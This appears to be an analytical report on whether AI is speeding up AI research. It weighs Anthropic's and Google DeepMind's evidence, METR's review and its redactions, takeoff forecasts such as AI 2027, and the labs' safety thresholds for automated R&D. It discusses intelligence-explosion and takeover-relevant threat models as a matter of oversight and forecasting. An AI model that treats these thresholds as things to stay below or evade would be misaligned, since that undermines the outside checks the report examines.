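By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

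The two companies' results may differ partly because they use different indexes. Public scores offer a rough check. If Anthropic had moved twice as fast as Google for a year, it should have gained a year of progress on Google at the old rate. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the public index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

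This is some evidence against a large and lasting difference in pace. The evidence isn't strong, because Anthropic may not have released its best models, and Google could have caught up by spending more on compute. Ideas also spread between companies, so a discovery that AI helped make at Anthropic could raise the scores of Google's next model.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

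Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without help, and AI could be a major factor in keeping it steady. But AI could be a "major factor" at almost any pace of progress, so the interview is much weaker evidence than the October report. Google's faster launch schedule doesn't show that progress sped up either, because a company that splits a year's improvement into four releases instead of one has four times as many launches and the same rate of progress. Google could make the later claim testable by publishing the slope of its index before and after AI took over most of the coding.

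### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The missing evidence concerns the most disputed points. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers can use the published index to argue about the 1.9 figure, but they have little besides METR's judgement for assessing the 80% figure. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

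Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. Brinsa reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is plausible, because a method that speeds up research at one company would probably do so at another. It also means that a company has more reason to withhold evidence of acceleration when that evidence is stronger.

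Publishing all the evidence would not end the disagreement, because other specialists might reach a different figure. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why outside access is still useful. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

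METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the models were to that threshold.

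Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to force disclosure. A milder remedy is to let more people see the evidence in confidence. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If two of the outside groups independently estimated AI's share of the acceleration, the gap between their estimates would show how far the result depends on judgement, and Anthropic would not have to publish any secrets.

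Evaluators can also make predictions. METR could publish a forecast of the AECI for October 2027, with a range, and keep its reasons confidential. Anyone could compare the forecast with the result, provided that Anthropic still reported the index and calculated it the same way.

### Faster, or faster and faster

Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since a feedback loop below the threshold can also double the pace. The pace would then level off at twice the old one, whereas with a self-sustaining loop it would keep rising. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these cases.

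A second year could show whether the pace is falling or still rising. The table starts in October 2026 at twice the old pace and shows how much progress would follow, measured in months at the old pace. In the first case the pace falls smoothly back to the old one within a year, and in the last it doubles again.

| What happens to the pace | First six months | Next six months | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
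| Falls back to the old pace | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Rises to four times the old pace | 14 | 20 | 35 |

Over the year, these paces average 1.4, 2 and 2.9 times the old pace. METR's interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so an equally precise estimate could narrowly separate the middle case from the other two. After six months, the differences would be too small to tell the cases apart. METR would also have to choose its assumption about task difficulty beforehand, because that choice alone moved its last estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, enough to turn almost any of these results into another.

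A return to the old pace would suggest a temporary cause, such as one very large model or recovery from a slow stretch. It could also mean that AI gave researchers a large but one-off boost, since in Cotra's third step an uplift that stops growing can't maintain the new pace for long. If progress stayed at twice the old pace, that would show the change was real, and would fit a loop that strengthens other inputs but doesn't sustain itself.

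If the pace kept rising, that would fit the view that acceleration will continue, but it would not be enough to prove it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and one reason may be that Anthropic can keep buying chips. If Anthropic's staff or compute also grew faster than before, that growth could account for the rise. Anthropic has proposed to report how it allocates its compute and AI's share of its research, and has published a first snapshot of both. Regular figures would show how much experiment compute had grown, which is the number missing from Tadepalli's argument.

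The clearest result would come from a year in which staff and chips grew more slowly. If their growth rate fell by half, the pace of progress would eventually halve too if the loop were below the threshold, but would keep rising if the loop were self-sustaining.

In the fastest case Cotra describes, the acceleration compounds as faster researchers build models that speed them up still more, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She wrote this on 6 November 2026, so the extrapolation will have failed if no such system exists by the end of 2027. A slower self-sustaining loop would still be possible, but it would have to show up in the pace of progress after accounting for growth in staff and chips.

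## Forecasts and thresholds set in advance

Years ago, some people forecast the speed of AI progress, giving odds or dates. AI companies have also said in advance how much acceleration would make them treat their own models as more dangerous. Several of these forecasts and thresholds can now be checked.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In this debate, "takeoff" means AI's rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. But the research project AI Impacts points out that the criteria for whether one has happened are usually ambiguous.

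In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a measurable test. He predicted a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. To double in four years, output has to grow by 19% a year on average. If growth reached 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% in successive years, and then 100%, Christiano would be right, because output would have more than doubled in the four years before the 100% year. If growth went from 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% straight to 100%, he would be wrong, because output would have risen by only about 25% in those first four years.

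Christiano reasons that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version. An AI system that can't quite double the economy in a year might still make it grow by 50%, and he expected this weaker system to arrive years rather than months before the stronger one.

Christiano later put the chance of a fast takeoff in this sense at about 30%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 85%. A slow takeoff would therefore move the odds towards Christiano's view by a factor of 70/15, or about 4.7, while a fast one would move them towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of 85/30, or about 2.8.

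The two sides give different odds on a publicly observable outcome, but the test's result may come too late to be useful. Kokotajlo objects that AI could take the world past a point of no return before economic growth picks up. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months inside one company could also be over before any statistics office published that year's figures.

### Odds on a gold medal

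In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff and looked for an event before it on which their forecasts differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI system would be capable of winning gold by 2025 at at least 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Yudkowsky had given a gold-medal result twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubled the odds in his favour, as much as a single six does in the loaded-die example. Without a gold medal, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10% (92/84).

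Both men had considered gold unlikely, so the clearest lesson is that AI improved at mathematics faster than either expected. The exact wording also mattered, because Christiano would have won a bet on a narrower event. He had given a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the contest's hardest problem, and Gemini got full marks on five problems but failed the sixth, which was the hardest.

The path to the medal also fits Christiano's view that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points the year before, one short of gold. But neither result tested the feedback loop, because a company could reach gold with more chips, more staff and better training in mathematics, without AI doing any of the research.

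### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted how much AI would speed up AI research. In the scenario, a leading company's AI systems make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would be without them. This multiplier rises to 1.9 by the end of the year and to 3 in January 2027. The systems fully automate coding in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

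In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025:

| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
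| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Overall, they estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The speed-up of research was also behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and they did not want that topic to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable, but the choice would have been more convincing if they had announced the method when they published the scenario.

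Their published graph forecasting METR's 80% time horizon also contained an error. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model. They reported both figures, so readers can judge the forecast by either the graph or the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall estimate to about 75% in July 2026. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also revised their forecasting model, which had relied on time horizons. People disagreed about which horizon would correspond to full automation of coding and whether the trend would keep getting steeper.

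Their preferred method now uses coding uplift. The target is an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months instead, the date is November 2027. Lifland and colleagues combine this method with two others, based on time horizons and revenue, and each of them publishes a separate forecast:

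| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that there would be no Automated Coder by April 2030, and Lifland gave nearly 50%. If there is none by then, the odds will shift about fivefold in favour of Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would excuse a forecast that was too early, but only if outsiders could confirm that the slowdown happened and how long it lasted.

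By late 2026, the scenario was ahead of events on some measures and behind on others. Its forecast that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026 was close to what happened. It overestimated time horizons. In a central run of its model, AI systems complete three-week coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but in November METR put the horizon at about one week even at a 50% success rate.

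Mowshowitz concludes from METR's assessment of Anthropic that research speed is several months ahead of the scenario. METR's main estimate of 1.9 equals the scenario's figure for the end of the year. But METR compared the growth of overall capability with its earlier rate, while the scenario's figure compares algorithmic progress with what the same company would achieve without AI. Cotra's conversion gives an algorithmic speed-up of two to three times, which would put events ahead of the scenario. If much of the gain came from extra experiment compute, as Tadepalli argues, the contribution of AI alone could be slightly behind the scenario.

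Uplift is also hard to use as a test, because nobody observes it directly. Kokotajlo's inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.4 by early November. At that time, Cotra guessed that Anthropic's researchers had an uplift of about 10 across all their work. Starting from 10, the formula reaches 20 in about five months. If no Automated Coder has appeared by the summer of 2027, either Cotra's estimate was too high or uplift has grown more slowly since.

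### Forecasts that were too low

Ryan Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, much lower than the scenario's forecast. Greenblatt takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and the gap comes mostly from a lower estimate of uplift. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7. Raising 1.7 to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent on labour, implies that algorithms would improve 1.34 times as fast. If algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year while training compute grew fourfold, overall progress would be about 1.16 times as fast, within the forecast range.

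The forecast was probably too low for Anthropic. Even if AI alone caused only 44% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, as Tadepalli calculates, the speed-up would be 1.4. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model six weeks earlier. But METR said that 1.3 would not have surprised it, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, so whether the forecast was too low also depends on which company it was about.

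Other forecasters were too cautious about AI in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

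AI Forecast Ledger's results seem to contradict Todd's. By August 2026, it had settled five well-known predictions, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. But the ledger collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", and predictions often get attention because they are extreme, so its record is weak evidence of what a typical forecaster expected.

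Surveys in which everyone answers the same questions avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one that was partly meant to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*. The respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the result was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by a factor of about two. Neither error shows whether AI was speeding up research.

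METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* concerns research more directly, because it examines what forecasters expect to happen if AI research accelerates. Two people might agree that research will triple in speed but disagree about the effects on national security. Nobody can score their conditional forecasts unless research does triple in speed, so it is important to also ask them how likely that is.

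### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

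- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without them.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

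In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth a year.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research in February 2026. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

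Although METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, most of the relevant researchers there and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic's public position then changed within weeks, mostly in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
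|---|---|
| August | Research is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expects |

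Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report and the wording of the policy on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

An outsider could not have established this alone. The published index gives a rough check on the pace, but the policy also allows Anthropic to rely on what it expects. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

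It makes sense for a safety threshold to include expectations, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time benchmarks reveal it, and a company that waits for proof will act too late. For the same reason, the threshold requires only that AI's role be plausible. But a rule meant to trigger early will sometimes trigger when nothing unusual is happening, so Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence of an explosion than a measured doubling would be. If Anthropic published the pace it expects and a date, its determination would become a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

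The definition has also changed. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". It compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year. The current version has no fixed number and uses the 81-fold figure only as an illustration. Growth of 196-fold, as in the earlier example with round numbers, would have fallen short of the old threshold but could meet the new one if the normal rate was 14-fold. The new definition is better at isolating AI's contribution, but it leaves more to Anthropic's judgement.

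The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. The earlier policy required Anthropic to upgrade its safeguards. The current one contains plans, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats. It also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A company has a reason to decide that it is still below a threshold if crossing it would bring burdensome obligations, and it may have a reason to announce that its research is speeding up if it is about to sell shares.

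### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 have similar thresholds:

| Company | Threshold | Required speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | none given | Its researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model works as a superhuman research scientist, or brings about a new generation of models much faster | 5 times, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
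| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | for example, 2 times | 2020 to 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress | 2 times | Progress without much help from AI |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the improvement from its model o1 to its successor o3, and its example of a fifth of the time is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Doubling the pace would cut this to ten weeks, which would meet Anthropic's threshold, and perhaps Google's, but fall far short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. With the same acceleration, one company could therefore declare its threshold met while another reported being well below its own.

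OpenAI's "High" level would be very hard to verify from outside, because only its researchers know how much a model helps them. The "Critical" level is better because it specifies a number, a fixed baseline and a minimum duration. However, it doesn't define "generation", and a company can call almost any improvement a new generation. OpenAI could fix this by defining a generation as the gap between o1 and o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Outsiders could then date each gain of that size among released models, but would still miss any models OpenAI didn't release.

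Google DeepMind's threshold also has a fixed baseline, but the word "substantially" leaves room for interpretation, even with a doubling given as an example. The company's October report of no significant speed-up is directly relevant to this threshold. However, the report used an internal index, and outsiders can check it only against public scores.

### Sceptics' predictions

A forecast is a fair test if it specifies an observable result, if nobody changes the definition of that result afterwards, and if a rival expected a different one. Sceptics often predict results that their rivals also expect, so their forecasts fail the last condition.

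Nathan Lambert predicted that *AI 2027* would not come true. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's own median date for automated coding was eight months later than the scenario's. Both now expect the scenario to miss its dates, so a miss would be little evidence for one view over the other.

Lambert's other prediction, that progress will look more linear than exponential, does conflict with rival forecasts, but he didn't specify how to measure progress. On Anthropic's index, linear progress would mean a constant slope, and METR found that the slope had nearly doubled. This would count against Lambert if he had chosen that index beforehand, but he didn't, so he can reasonably say that he meant a different measure.

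The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more definite commitment in December 2024. He bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks, which include writing long programs without bugs and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus stands to win ten times as much as he could lose, so he could sensibly have accepted the bet even if he thought AI had an 85% chance of succeeding. Losing would therefore not show that he had been very wrong. The bet would be more informative if he had also published the probability he gave to AI succeeding.

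The bet is also about what AI can do, and most of the tasks have little to do with AI research. A sceptic about the feedback loop would need to predict the pace of progress instead. For example, Lambert could say that between October 2026 and October 2027, Anthropic's index will rise no more than 1.5 times as fast as it did before October 2025. Kokotajlo could name a higher figure, and both could agree on how METR should calculate the slope.
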